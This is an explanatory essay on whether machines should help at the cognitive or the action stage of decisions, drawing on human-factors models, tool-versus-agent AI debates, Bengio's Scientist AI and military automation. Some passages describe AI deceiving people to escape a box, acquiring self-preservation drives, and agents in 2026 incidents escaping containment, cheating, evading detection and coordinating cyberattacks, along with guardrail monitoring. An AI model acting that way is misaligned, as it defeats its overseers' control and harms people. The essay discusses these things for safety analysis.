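# Whether machines should assist human decisions at the cognitive stage or the action stage

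## The stages of a decision and the ways to divide them

Function allocation is the question of which parts of a task should go to a person and which to a machine. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, were already working on it soon after the Second World War. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list comparing what people and machines each do better. Engineers of that era mostly automated physical functions, according to *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013). Machines that help with thinking came later, as computers spread through the workplace.

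A machine can now help a person work out what to do, or it can carry out what the person has decided, and some machines do both. This choice hardly came up in Fitts's day. People disagree about which kind of help is more useful and which is safer. Part of the disagreement is about words, because authors divide a decision at different points but use the same names for the parts.

### From three phases to four stages

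Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who studied how organisations make decisions, proposed an early division that is still widely taught. *The new science of management decision* (Simon, 1960) splits the process into intelligence, design and choice. Intelligence, in its military sense, means finding out what is going on and noticing that something calls for a decision. Design means working out possible courses of action, and choice means picking one of them. UBS, the Swiss bank, stresses in a primer on Simon's ideas that he saw these as interlinked activities. A manager who can't choose between two plans may well go back and look for more facts or a third plan. The primer also relates the phases to bounded rationality, Simon's idea that people decide with incomplete information and limited attention, and so settle for something workable.

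None of the three phases covers carrying out the choice, which is natural in a book about managers, since other people usually carry out their decisions. Teachers have added this stage. *Stages of Decision Making*, a University of Houston course slide, puts implementation after choice. It compares choice to a jury and implementation to a telephone book, meaning a system that delivers a routine answer. The comparison makes execution seem routine, a description that fits a telephone book better than a machine that puts drugs into someone's vein.

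Human-factors researchers had to include execution because machines were already doing much of it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four classes of function that a machine can take on. To illustrate all four, suppose a hospital patient's blood pressure starts to fall two days after an operation.

1. **Information acquisition.** A bedside monitor tracks pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and sounds an alert when the pressure drops below a set value.
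2. **Information analysis.** Software combines those readings with the laboratory results and returns a diagnosis: probably an infection, probably not internal bleeding.
3. **Decision and action selection**, or "selection" for short. The system settles on a treatment, in this case antibiotics and fluids and not a return to the operating theatre.
4. **Action implementation**, or execution. An infusion pump, which feeds fluids and drugs into a vein at a set rate, delivers the treatment.

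A person could do any of these jobs instead. A nurse might notice the patient's colour before the monitor sounds, and a doctor might make the diagnosis at the bedside. The stages are also fairly independent. A doctor can take the software's diagnosis and choose the treatment unaided, or enter their own diagnosis and let the system pick the drug.

Simon's phases match this scheme only roughly. Intelligence covers acquisition and at least part of analysis, choice corresponds to selection, and design has no stage of its own. Researchers who use the four-stage model generally count a machine that draws up a list of options as a mild case of automated selection. This makes some sense, because giving a doctor a list of two treatments already rules out all the others.

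Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a design tool. For each stage, the designer asks how much to automate. The designer judges the answer mainly by its effect on the performance of the people involved, but also considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. The researchers think this is necessary because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and can leave people with new coordination work.

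### How much of a stage

Asking how much to automate calls for a scale, and the best-known one is older than the four-stage model. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about remotely controlled underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms, which could work where divers could go only at great risk. Their scale of levels of automation has ten rungs and runs from complete human control to complete computer control. Six of the rungs give the idea:

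- At level 2 the computer helps by setting out the options.
- At level 4 it picks one option, which the person is free to ignore.
- At level 5 it picks an option and carries it out if the person approves.
- At level 6 it announces its choice and goes ahead unless the person stops it in time.
- At level 7 it does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
- At level 10 it decides and acts without reference to the person at all.

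The step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks. If the doctor is busy with another patient and doesn't answer, the pump stays off at level 5 but starts at level 6.

Level 1, the lowest on the scale, exists in two versions. In the older version, as reproduced by Designing Buildings, a construction industry wiki, the human operator does the task and then turns it over to the computer to implement. In the similar version on PetroWiki, a petroleum engineers' wiki, the person does the whole task "except for actual operation by machine". Parasuraman and colleagues changed level 1 so that the computer gives no help of any kind. In the older version, a machine does the physical work even at the level with the most human control, which makes sense on the seabed, where nobody is there to do it by hand.

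SUPERMAN, an experimental MIT system from the same years, illustrates this arrangement. To have a mechanical arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and used dedicated buttons to enter commands to grip with a certain force, turn half a circle and pull. If the arm then met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, and the program sent the arm back for another turn. The operator had made nearly every choice beforehand. During the work, the machine tested only whether the nut was off, and the operator could take control at any point.

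From level 2 upwards, the scale mostly describes selection. Its levels differ in who picks the option, whether the person has to consent, and what the person is told afterwards. They are of little help to a designer deciding how to divide data gathering or diagnosis between person and machine. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by giving each of the four stages its own level. A system then has a profile, such as high automation of analysis, low automation of selection and no automation of execution. Researchers who want a single ranking use the degree of automation, which Hancock and colleagues define as increasing with both higher levels and later stages.

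### Two lines between thinking and acting

The stages of a decision can conveniently be grouped into two. In the cognitive stage, a person or machine gathers and analyses information and compares the options. In the action stage, a person or machine carries out the chosen option. Selection, the choice of one option, falls between the two, and some authors place it in the cognitive stage while others place it in the action stage.

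Much human-factors research puts acquiring and analysing information on one side of the line, and selecting and executing an action on the other. Christopher Wickens divides the stages this way in his part of the article by Hancock and colleagues, where automation of the "later stages" means action selection and execution together. The division reflects how automation changes the person's thinking. A doctor still has to think of a treatment when a machine only reports and diagnoses, but only has to judge the treatment when the machine names one. People also remember actions less well when they did not generate them.

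In ordinary speech, the line between thinking and acting falls after selection. People say that someone made up their mind and then acted, which makes choosing the last step of thinking. On this view, even a very specific recommendation is advice, and the action begins when somebody carries out the choice. The line is based on what happens to the patient rather than on the doctor's reasoning. Until a drug enters the vein, a wrong choice has wasted some time but can still be reversed.

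Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads the monitors, diagnoses the infection and displays an instruction to start antibiotics, which a doctor signs and a nurse carries out. If the line between the cognitive and action stages is drawn before selection, the software takes part in the action stage, but if it is drawn after selection, the software gives only cognitive help. Two members of the hospital's board could therefore agree on how the software works and that machines should be limited to the cognitive stage, yet vote opposite ways on buying it.

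Both usages are valid, and applying only one to every author would distort some of their claims, so the following sections state which dividing line each author uses.

### Four allocations

For most purposes, acquisition and analysis can count as one job, which leaves three to assign: finding out what is wrong, selecting a response, and executing it. If each job goes to either a person or a machine, there are eight possible arrangements, and most of the debate is about four of them.

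| Allocation | Finds out and analyses | Selects | Executes | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine informs and the person acts | Machine | Person | Person | Software flags the falling pressure and reports a probable infection. A doctor chooses antibiotics and a nurse gives them by hand. |
| The person decides and the machine acts | Person | Person | Machine | A doctor examines the patient, makes the diagnosis and sets the dose. The pump delivers it. |
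| The machine directs and people act | Machine | Machine | People | Software makes the diagnosis and issues the treatment order. A nurse gives the drug. |
| The machine does everything | Machine | Machine | Machine | Software detects the problem, picks the drug and the rate, and runs the pump. |

Both dividing lines give the same classification for every row except the one in which the machine directs. If the line is drawn after selection, that machine is confined to the cognitive stage, but if it is drawn before selection, the machine has taken over the most important part of the action stage. This arrangement is also the least familiar of the four as an idea, though drivers who follow a navigation app turn by turn use something close to it.

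In one of the other four arrangements, people do every stage, as in a hospital ward without machines. In two more, a person analyses and a machine selects, as when a doctor enters a diagnosis and the system returns a prescription. These two differ only in whether a nurse or a pump then gives the drug. In the last, which combines the table's top two rows, the machine analyses, the person selects, and the machine executes.

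That combination is easy to confuse with level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, in which the machine proposes a single treatment and waits for approval. A doctor who weighs three treatments and orders one has clearly made a selection. But if the software has already picked a treatment and the doctor clicks "approve", an observer can't tell from the click whether the doctor selected it or only consented to it, because that depends on whether the doctor would have turned down a bad proposal.

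The four allocations are best taken as fixed points for comparison, because a real system may fall between two of them or move from one to another within an hour. A person and a computer can share a job by working on it at once, or trade it back and forth. Some systems change the division of work while they run, which Hancock and colleagues call adaptive automation. Their examples include an aid for Apache helicopter pilots that let the pilot negotiate with the automation over who would do which flight task.

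### Oversight burden

Whenever a machine takes on a task, someone must notice when the machine goes wrong. Oversight burden is the time, attention and knowledge a person needs to catch a machine's errors before they do harm. These three can vary separately, as two faults on the ward show.

Suppose the software reports an infection when the patient is bleeding internally. Catching this error takes a good deal of knowledge, which a new member of staff might lack. Someone has to examine the patient, read the laboratory results and see that the diagnosis doesn't fit. But the check happens once, at a known moment, and the diagnosis harms nobody until someone acts on it or fails to act on the bleeding.

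If the diagnosis is right but the pump runs at ten times the ordered rate, very little knowledge is needed to spot the fault, because anyone who compares the display with the order will see it. But spotting it in time requires constant attention, because the fault can begin at any hour and some drugs can do damage within a few minutes. Either a person has to watch the pump, or a second device has to monitor it and someone has to trust that device.

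These two examples suggest that the burden an allocation places on people depends on which errors are likely and how fast each does harm. They don't establish that help at the cognitive stage always demands expertise and help at the action stage always demands vigilance. When a monitor fails to sound an alert, for example, the error is one of information, but catching it takes vigilance.

The level of automation also affects when the doctor can check the treatment. At level 5, the machine waits for the doctor's approval, so the doctor can finish checking before treatment begins. At level 6, the doctor needs the same knowledge to veto the treatment but must apply it before the machine's deadline. At level 7, the machine reports the treatment only after carrying it out, when checking can help undo the damage or protect the next patient but cannot prevent the error.

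Oversight burden is the amount of checking people would need to do. They may actually do less, since a hospital can easily staff a ward with too few people to do it all. The burden is different from workload, which is the total effort a task takes. A pump that takes over the tedious work of regulating a drip lowers the nurse's workload but adds a new thing to check.

### Three senses of agency

Arguments over these allocations are often about who is "really" deciding, or whether people keep their agency. "Agency" can mean at least three things, and when the machine directs and people act, people have some of them but not others.

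Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. On the ward, the doctor who signs the treatment order has this authority, whether they study the order for ten minutes or sign it hurriedly.

A party has causal influence over an outcome to the extent that the outcome would have been different if that party had acted differently. If the doctor signs every order the software produces, a different order would have led to a different treatment. The software therefore has a large influence on which drug the patient gets, and so do the people who built it and set its thresholds. The nurse has some influence too, since a nurse can refuse to give a drug that looks wrong.

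The third sense is responsibility, which can be felt or assigned, and the two need not match. A nurse who connected the bag may feel responsible for what followed, despite having had no part in choosing the drug, while an inquiry may hold the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer responsible.

Economists also use the term real authority for effective control over what gets decided, which often lies with whoever holds the information. It is close to causal influence but narrower, because it concerns only the selection and not everything that affects the outcome. A blocked pump can change what happens to the patient as much as any diagnosis can, but it has neither formal nor real authority. The software that issues the treatment order is harder to classify, because the hospital's rules give it no right to decide anything, yet its orders settle the treatment if they always go through. The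 claim that the doctor "stays in control" of such a system may therefore be true only of formal authority.

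## The case for machines that inform while people choose and act

Supporters of having machines inform while people choose and act have usually started from the observation that finding things out takes most of the time and that machines are good at it. If real authority tends to lie with whoever holds the information, however, it may seem odd to give machines this work and expect people to stay in charge.

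### Where the time goes

In the spring and summer of 1957, J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much of the early research on interactive computing, tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he counted as work. He reports in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that he did this after looking for a time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, like the ones engineers made of factory work, and finding none.

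He estimated that he spent about 85 per cent of his thinking time on preparation. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours teaching an assistant to plot them, but saw the relations as soon as the graphs were finished. Another time, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the results to one scale, then found his answer in a few seconds. He also noticed, to his embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical work it would involve.

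The figure comes from Licklider's observation of himself, a sample he knew was inadequate and hoped was untypical. But if it is even roughly right, a machine that did all the preparation would free more than five hours for every hour he spent on the rest, while one that only carried out his decisions would free none of that time.

Licklider wanted people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. People would also handle very unlikely situations, partly because programs of that period stopped at any case the programmer had not foreseen. The computer could suggest a course of action, and even do a simple evaluation of it if there was enough data for a formal statistical analysis, but a person would judge the suggestion. Licklider therefore left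 the choice of action to people, while giving the computer much of the work leading up to it.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. To avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines could do much military thinking by themselves from about 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. His case rests on what people and machines are each better at, so it weakens as machines improve at the jobs he reserved for people. Later supporters have given reasons that depend less on machines' weaknesses.

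### Prediction and judgment

One such reason is automation's effect on the people who work with it. Parasuraman and colleagues asked designers to consider four effects in particular: mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening in the system and what will happen next), complacency and loss of skill. On the ward, software that picks the treatment lowers the doctor's workload more than software that only combines the readings into one picture, but the doctor gets less practice at choosing and has less reason to follow the patient's condition closely. Where mistakes can do serious harm, these effects are a reason to automate information work heavily and selection less. A person doesn't need to make every choice, since a hospital loses little by letting software decide when to reorder gloves.

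The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make a similar division, between prediction and judgment, in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They treat artificial intelligence as a fall in the cost of prediction, which they define as using the information one has to produce information one lacks. Judgment, in their sense, is working out how much each possible outcome is worth. A decision needs both, so cheaper prediction makes good judgment more valuable.

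Suppose the ward's software puts the chance of internal bleeding at 10 per cent. The doctor can order a scan before treating the patient for infection, but the scan would delay the antibiotics. If the doctor thinks missing a bleed is 20 times as bad as the delay, the scan is worth ordering whenever the chance of bleeding is above 5 per cent, so the doctor orders it. A colleague who accepts the same prediction but thinks missing a bleed is only five times as bad as the delay would order the scan only if the chance were above 20 per cent, and so would treat the infection without it.

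On this account, machines should stop before selection, because selection depends on values. But people can sometimes state their values in advance. Once the hospital has settled on the figure of 20, software can apply the 1-in-20 rule to every patient, and no doctor has to choose. The economists' division is therefore a better reason for people to supply the values than for them to make each choice. The case for having people make each choice is strongest when nobody could write the values down beforehand, because the cases differ too much or because people find out what they care about only when they face the choice.

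### Tools and oracles

In AI safety, the same allocation is also meant to provide the benefit of a very capable machine without giving it power to act. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his review of a charity concerned with the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. The institute hoped to work out a safe utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is, for such an AI to maximise. Karnofsky put the chance that this plan would end in disaster above 90 per cent, even if a hundred leading experts had checked the safety argument, mainly because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

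Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI". In his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to a person, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually have software display the action instead of executing it, since most modern software already keeps the calculation as a separate step.

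Karnofsky draws the line after selection, because his tool may name a single best action. Whether a tool only informs depends partly on its user. A driver who compares three routes is choosing with a machine's help, but one who uses the same program to follow the top route turn by turn, without looking at the others, has moved to the allocation in which the machine directs and people act.

The tool also differs from the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. In the discussions Karnofsky had read, the oracle was an agent with its own goals, which people kept in a box and hoped to control by force. In another version, its designers had given it the goal of answering helpfully, and Karnofsky thought doing this would be about as hard as designing a safe utility function. An agent in a box might lie if that would help it escape. A tool may misread a question and rank the options badly, but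 Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately. Deceptive answers are harder to catch than ordinary mistakes, which often look odd, because they are made to look right.

*Tools versus agents*, a forum post on Karnofsky's proposal, describes an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans. The first is to kill everyone, and the second is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would execute whichever plan scored higher. A tool would list both, and any reader would reject the first. But a plan with thousands of steps could have an equally bad consequence in one of them, and the user would see only a summary. The tool would have to include in that summary whatever a person might object to, which is much harder than showing routes on a map.

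Karnofsky also complained that writers on the subject assumed that a superintelligent AI would be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) traces that assumption to an idealised model of human decision-makers.

### Scientist AI

Google Maps has no goals because nobody programmed any into it, but a system that learns could acquire goals nobody programmed, even if it only answers questions. Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, thinks a language model may pick up human drives, including self-preservation, from the text it learns to imitate. Training that rewards answers people like may then teach it to flatter or deceive.

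*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a "Scientist AI", whose training would keep it from acquiring goals from the start. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it to speed up research, and engineers could use it to vet the actions of AI agents and to help build more capable AI safely. The core system again stops before selection. It estimates how likely things are and leaves the choice to people or other software.

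*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training in more detail. The training data separate claims from facts. If a web page says that a drug cures headaches, the data record as fact only that the page said so. They include the claim itself as a hypothesis, and the system, called the Predictor, has to give it a probability that helps explain who said what. The aim is for the Predictor to learn why people write as they do without learning to imitate them.

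The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of it may reward the Predictor for what its answers bring about. Suppose the trainers published forecasts of bank failures and kept the versions of the Predictor whose forecasts came true. Some forecasts come true because depositors read them and withdraw their money, so the trainers would be selecting for a Predictor that causes bank failures. Consequence invariance forbids such training, but the Predictor may still forecast what would happen if someone published its answer.

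From these requirements and some further assumptions, Bengio and his co-authors derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even through a safety filter, would raise the risk of a specified harm past a set threshold. They group all the Predictors that could exist before training by how badly they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most 1 in 10,000.

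The proof is a few lines of algebra and doesn't give a value for R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in the training steers the Predictor towards such answers. They leave out harm from honest mistakes, misuse by people, and agents that someone builds around the Predictor. They also judge danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so they would not count a hazard that the data don't reveal.

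Nobody has yet shown that the whole design works in practice. The 2026 paper gives requirements for sorting claims from facts, but not a finished algorithm. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build the system, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

### Between a wrong answer and a harm

Supporters of this allocation have very different machines in mind, but they share a safety argument. Advice does nothing until someone acts on it, so a person can catch the machine's errors before they cause harm. Suppose a hospital ward's software gives wrong advice about 5 patients in 100 and the doctor catches 4 of those 5 errors. Then 1 patient in 100 gets the wrong treatment. If the doctor catches none, the patients are no safer than if the machine chose and acted by itself. The argument therefore depends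 on people rejecting bad advice, and only experiments can establish how often they do.

The case for machines that inform also depends on silence being harmless. Bengio and his co-authors assume in their safety analysis that withholding an answer is the cautious course, and they note that settings where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. In a hospital, for example, if a monitor fails to warn staff that a patient is bleeding, the bleeding continues and the staff have no bad advice to reject.

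Supporters add that the person keeps skill and responsibility. A doctor who chooses treatments every day can still choose one when the software is down, and can explain the choice to an inquiry. But people keep only the skills they practise. If software always makes the diagnosis, doctors will get worse at diagnosing, and so at catching the software's mistakes. Licklider's list of mechanical work had the same problem, because it included working out the consequences of a set of assumptions as well as plotting graphs. Getting rusty at reasoning would harm a scientist's work more than getting rusty at plotting. A hospital could have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the software's. This would preserve the skill and provide an independent check, but it would take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

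Finally, people can compare a wrong answer with other sources. The doctor can look at the laboratory results, ask a colleague or run a second program before treating the patient. People can also check a machine's answers against each other. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent probability that a news source is careful, and a report from that source a 90 per cent probability of being true if the source is careful and 50 per cent if it is careless. The probability that the report is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78 per cent. If the model answers 60 per cent when asked directly, at least one of its answers must be wrong.

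Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran this check on seven current language models, none of which had Scientist AI's training. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts, each in a separate conversation so that it could not copy its earlier answers. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the calculated one by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were significantly less consistent. GLM's inconsistencies mostly changed with the wording of the question, so averaging answers across wordings would reduce them. Gemini's tended to persist across wordings.

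In every model, two answers that differed more also tended to be further from the truth. A user can therefore pick out some unreliable answers without knowing the right ones. Potash points out that part of this link is mathematically unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Even when the two answers nearly matched, the models' direct answers were off by an average amount equivalent to roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for a probability near 50 per cent. A doctor who used only this check would miss any error that the software made consistently.

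### Why developers build agents anyway

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs would not remain tools. His economic argument is that having a person read and approve everything is slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its machine act will outcompete a firm that does not. He also argued that an agent can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. Choosing these well improves a system's predictions too, so a system that takes no actions would end up worse even at giving advice.

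Karnofsky had already answered some versions of this. He said that a tool that needs more data can recommend how to collect it, and that people can drop individual steps of human review once they have seen that those steps work as intended. This is sensible engineering, but each step dropped for convenience, the reason Branwen gives, moves the tool closer to being an agent. Karnofsky also responded to the objection that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He replied that anyone so reckless was unlikely to stop to use a theory of safe goals, and he thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, but in making it he concedes that tools will not win the race by themselves.

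Branwen's economic prediction has held up well. In an interview with Fortune, relayed by Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. Supporters of tools also have more reason to worry about agents. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated to launch cyberattacks. These incidents are evidence that agents are dangerous, but they don't contradict Branwen's claim that developers will build them.

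Bengio answers the argument from learning by separating the part that predicts from the part that acts. The 2025 proposal would use the system's predictions to design experiments, so that scientific discovery would not need an agent trained by reward. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that in the later design, separate code that people can audit handles web searches and other tool use. The results of using the Predictor can enter the data only for a later round of training. The complete system can then seek information without anyone rewarding the Predictor for what it causes. It is an open question whether a Predictor trained this way could keep up with agents that learn directly from their actions, and the safety theorem doesn't address it.

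LawZero's first planned product would also do more than inform people. Be Giant describes it as a guardrail, software that would estimate the risk of an action proposed by another AI system and block the action if the risk was too high. The 2026 paper's version of this rule, which decides whether to release an answer, compares the odds of harm with and without the release on a logarithmic scale. A rise from a 1 to a 2 per cent chance of harm is about 0.7 on that scale, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer and a threshold of 1 would let it through. People set the threshold, but a guardrail of this kind could then block or allow each action without a person's approval.

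People would also find this guardrail hard to check. Bengio considers it "really important" that the guardrail be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If the agent is too capable for people to supervise, so is the guardrail, and people have to trust its training.

### When there is no time to ask

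A guardrail works automatically because agents act faster than people can read. Licklider worried about speed too, but in his day the delay was in getting an answer from the computer. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and gets the result next week, after the battle is over, even though the computer took under six minutes to produce it. Computers now answer in seconds, and people often take longer to read the answer, weigh it and act.

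One reply is that the person can choose in advance. A doctor can order the pump to stop if the patient's blood pressure falls below a certain value, and the pump can then respond at once. This works when the doctor can foresee the emergency, but it preserves only part of the allocation because a machine carries out the choice. Another reply is that many important decisions are slow anyway. A research group choosing its next experiment can take an afternoon to consider the machine's advice, and scientific research is the main use that Bengio and his co-authors propose for Scientist AI apart from work on other AI systems. Even so, a hospital that makes thousands of unhurried decisions a day may not have enough doctors to think about each one.

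How much delay is worth accepting depends on how many errors it prevents. Suppose the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the doctor catches half of those errors. Waiting for the doctor then prevents one error in every 100 cases, which is worthwhile only if that error would do more harm than 100 delays. If the software improves until it is wrong in 0.2 per cent of cases, and the doctor still catches half, one prevented error has to outweigh 1,000 delays. Better machines therefore weaken the case for waiting, unless the remaining errors are much worse than those eliminated. Bengio and his co-authors worry about such errors, which might be rare but would serve a goal that nobody meant the machine to have.

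## The case for people who decide while machines carry out

In the opposite arrangement, the person decides first and the machine then acts at its own speed. A doctor examines the patient, chooses the drug and sets the dose, and the infusion pump delivers it through the night without further instructions. Supporters usually draw the line between thinking and acting after the choice of action, so that the person does all the thinking. In *Telerobotics*, Niemeyer (2016) describes remotely operated robots this way, with the human user making any planning or cognitive decisions and the robot responsible for carrying them out mechanically.

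The case for machines that carry out people's decisions comes from work in which acting on a decision takes longer, is more dangerous or must happen faster than making it. A scientist like Licklider, who spent most of his thinking time on preparation, would gain little from such a machine.

### Supervisory control

Early remote-controlled robots, such as mechanical arms for handling nuclear waste, needed a person to control them continuously, according to Sheridan (2016) in *Human–Robot Interaction*. Continuous control works badly over long distances. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel each way between the Earth and the Moon, so an operator on Earth who moves an arm there sees the result more than two and a half seconds later. By then the arm may have dropped what it was holding. In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and other engineers got round the delay by having the operator send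 a short-term goal, such as closing the grip until it reached a certain force. A computer next to the arm then used the arm's own sensors to reach that goal. This helped even when there was no delay, because the computer could react faster than a person.

Sheridan calls the method supervisory control and compares it to managing staff. The supervisor gives directives, the machine turns them into detailed action, and the supervisor gets a summary back. In a 2021 chapter on the subject he divides the supervisor's job into five roles, which follow one another in time. On the ward they would look like this:

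1. **Plan.** The doctor decides what the drug should achieve, how much to give, and how low the patient's blood pressure may fall before someone must act.
2. **Teach.** A nurse puts the plan into a form the pump can use, by entering the rate, the total volume and the alarm limits.
3. **Monitor.** The nurse checks the display and the patient from time to time.
4. **Intervene.** If the rate is wrong or the patient gets worse, the nurse stops the pump or changes its settings.
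5. **Learn.** Afterwards, the staff look at what happened and set the next patient's pump differently.

Most of the person's effort comes before and after the machine's work, but people can plan and teach only what they can foresee. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes the SUPERMAN arm, whose operator handles the unpredictable parts of a task while the machine performs the well-defined ones. Whether a task is well defined is a stricter test for giving it to a machine than whether it counts as thinking or acting, since some actions are hard to define in advance.

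### Centaurs

Paul Scharre, a former American infantryman who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applies a similar idea to war. *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (Scharre, 2015) compares two uncrewed aircraft. A pilot on the ground flies the Predator with a stick and rudder, while the Global Hawk largely flies itself and a person directs it with a keyboard and mouse. Scharre expected more aircraft like the Global Hawk, with people in command "at the mission level". Machines are fast and precise, but he calls them brittle because they fail badly outside the conditions their programmers planned for. People are slower but adapt better.

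He calls a team that combines the two a centaur, after the mythical creature that is half human, half horse. The name comes from a form of chess that Garry Kasparov started after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In those games, a chess program looked for blunders and missed opportunities, while the human player managed the strategy and chose the move.

Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), separates three jobs people do when they use a weapon. As essential operators, they make it work. As moral agents, they judge whether force is justified. As fail-safes, they stop the weapon if it goes wrong or the situation changes.

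Over Serbia in April 1999, an American crew acted as a weapon's operators, moral agents and fail-safes within seconds. They had launched it at what they understood to be a radar, and one of them was steering it remotely using a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the weapon into an empty field. Scharre would automate only the steering. A satellite-guided bomb doesn't need a crew to steer it, but they can still act as moral agents and fail-safes if they can watch the target and call the bomb off.

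His main example of such a division is C-RAM, a gun system that protects American bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Radars find and track incoming fire. The system aims itself and marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as a no-fire zone, but it fires on a target only after a person presses a button to authorise it. An operator whom Scharre quotes explains that people confirm that the target really is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, but don't control the firing.

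Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker. Because each shot needs its own authorisation, one mistake can't set off a series of others. In the 2003 Iraq war, the American Patriot missile system shot down friendly aircraft in two engagements, although people were involved in both. Its operators could then halt it before it hit more. Scharre attributes the shootings partly to "unwarranted trust" in the automation. He therefore wants armies to train operators to exercise judgment, since otherwise they are in control only in name.

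C-RAM is a mixed case. The machine finds the target and proposes the shot, and the person consents, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Someone had already chosen the goal by deciding to defend the base and switching the system on. Deveraux (2026) argues that American policy on autonomous weapons should define human judgment throughout the engagement process, without focusing too heavily on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

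### Four steps of the argument

On this view, people should decide what to achieve because that is the most important choice, such as whether destroying a radar is worth destroying a church. Scharre adds a legal reason. In a lecture covered by Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, he said that an autonomous weapon is no more a legal agent than a rifle is. The laws of war bind people, so a person must apply them and answer for the result.

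Second, the machine doesn't frame the options. A doctor who reads "probably an infection" on a screen starts from infection and may never think of bleeding. Automation bias can't affect the diagnosis if the doctor examines the patient unaided, because there is no suggestion to follow. The doctor who signs the order also holds the information, so formal and real authority stay with the same person.

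This advantage holds only when people do all the deciding and machines only carry out the decisions. C-RAM is already a mixture, because its operators see targets that the radar has found. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe a more troubling mixture in Gaza, where an Israeli system called Lavender estimated how likely each person was to belong to a terrorist group. By their account, analysts spent an average of 20 seconds reviewing each target the system sent them, and often checked only that the target was a man. People formally made the decision before each strike, but the system had already shaped it by selecting the targets they reviewed.

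Third, an instruction gives people something to check the machine against. A nurse can check that a pump is delivering the dose a doctor ordered without knowing why the doctor chose it, and people seldom argue about whether a mismatch is a fault.

Finally, one person can do far more. Scharre wrote in 2015 that one person could already command several aircraft at once, but that the habit of assigning a pilot to each was holding this back. The gain can be just as large in an office. Suppose an administrator needs 40 minutes to arrange a colleague's trip, and so can arrange 12 trips in an eight-hour day. If she can instruct a machine in 5 minutes and check its work in another 5, she can arrange 48.

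### When human judgment adds less

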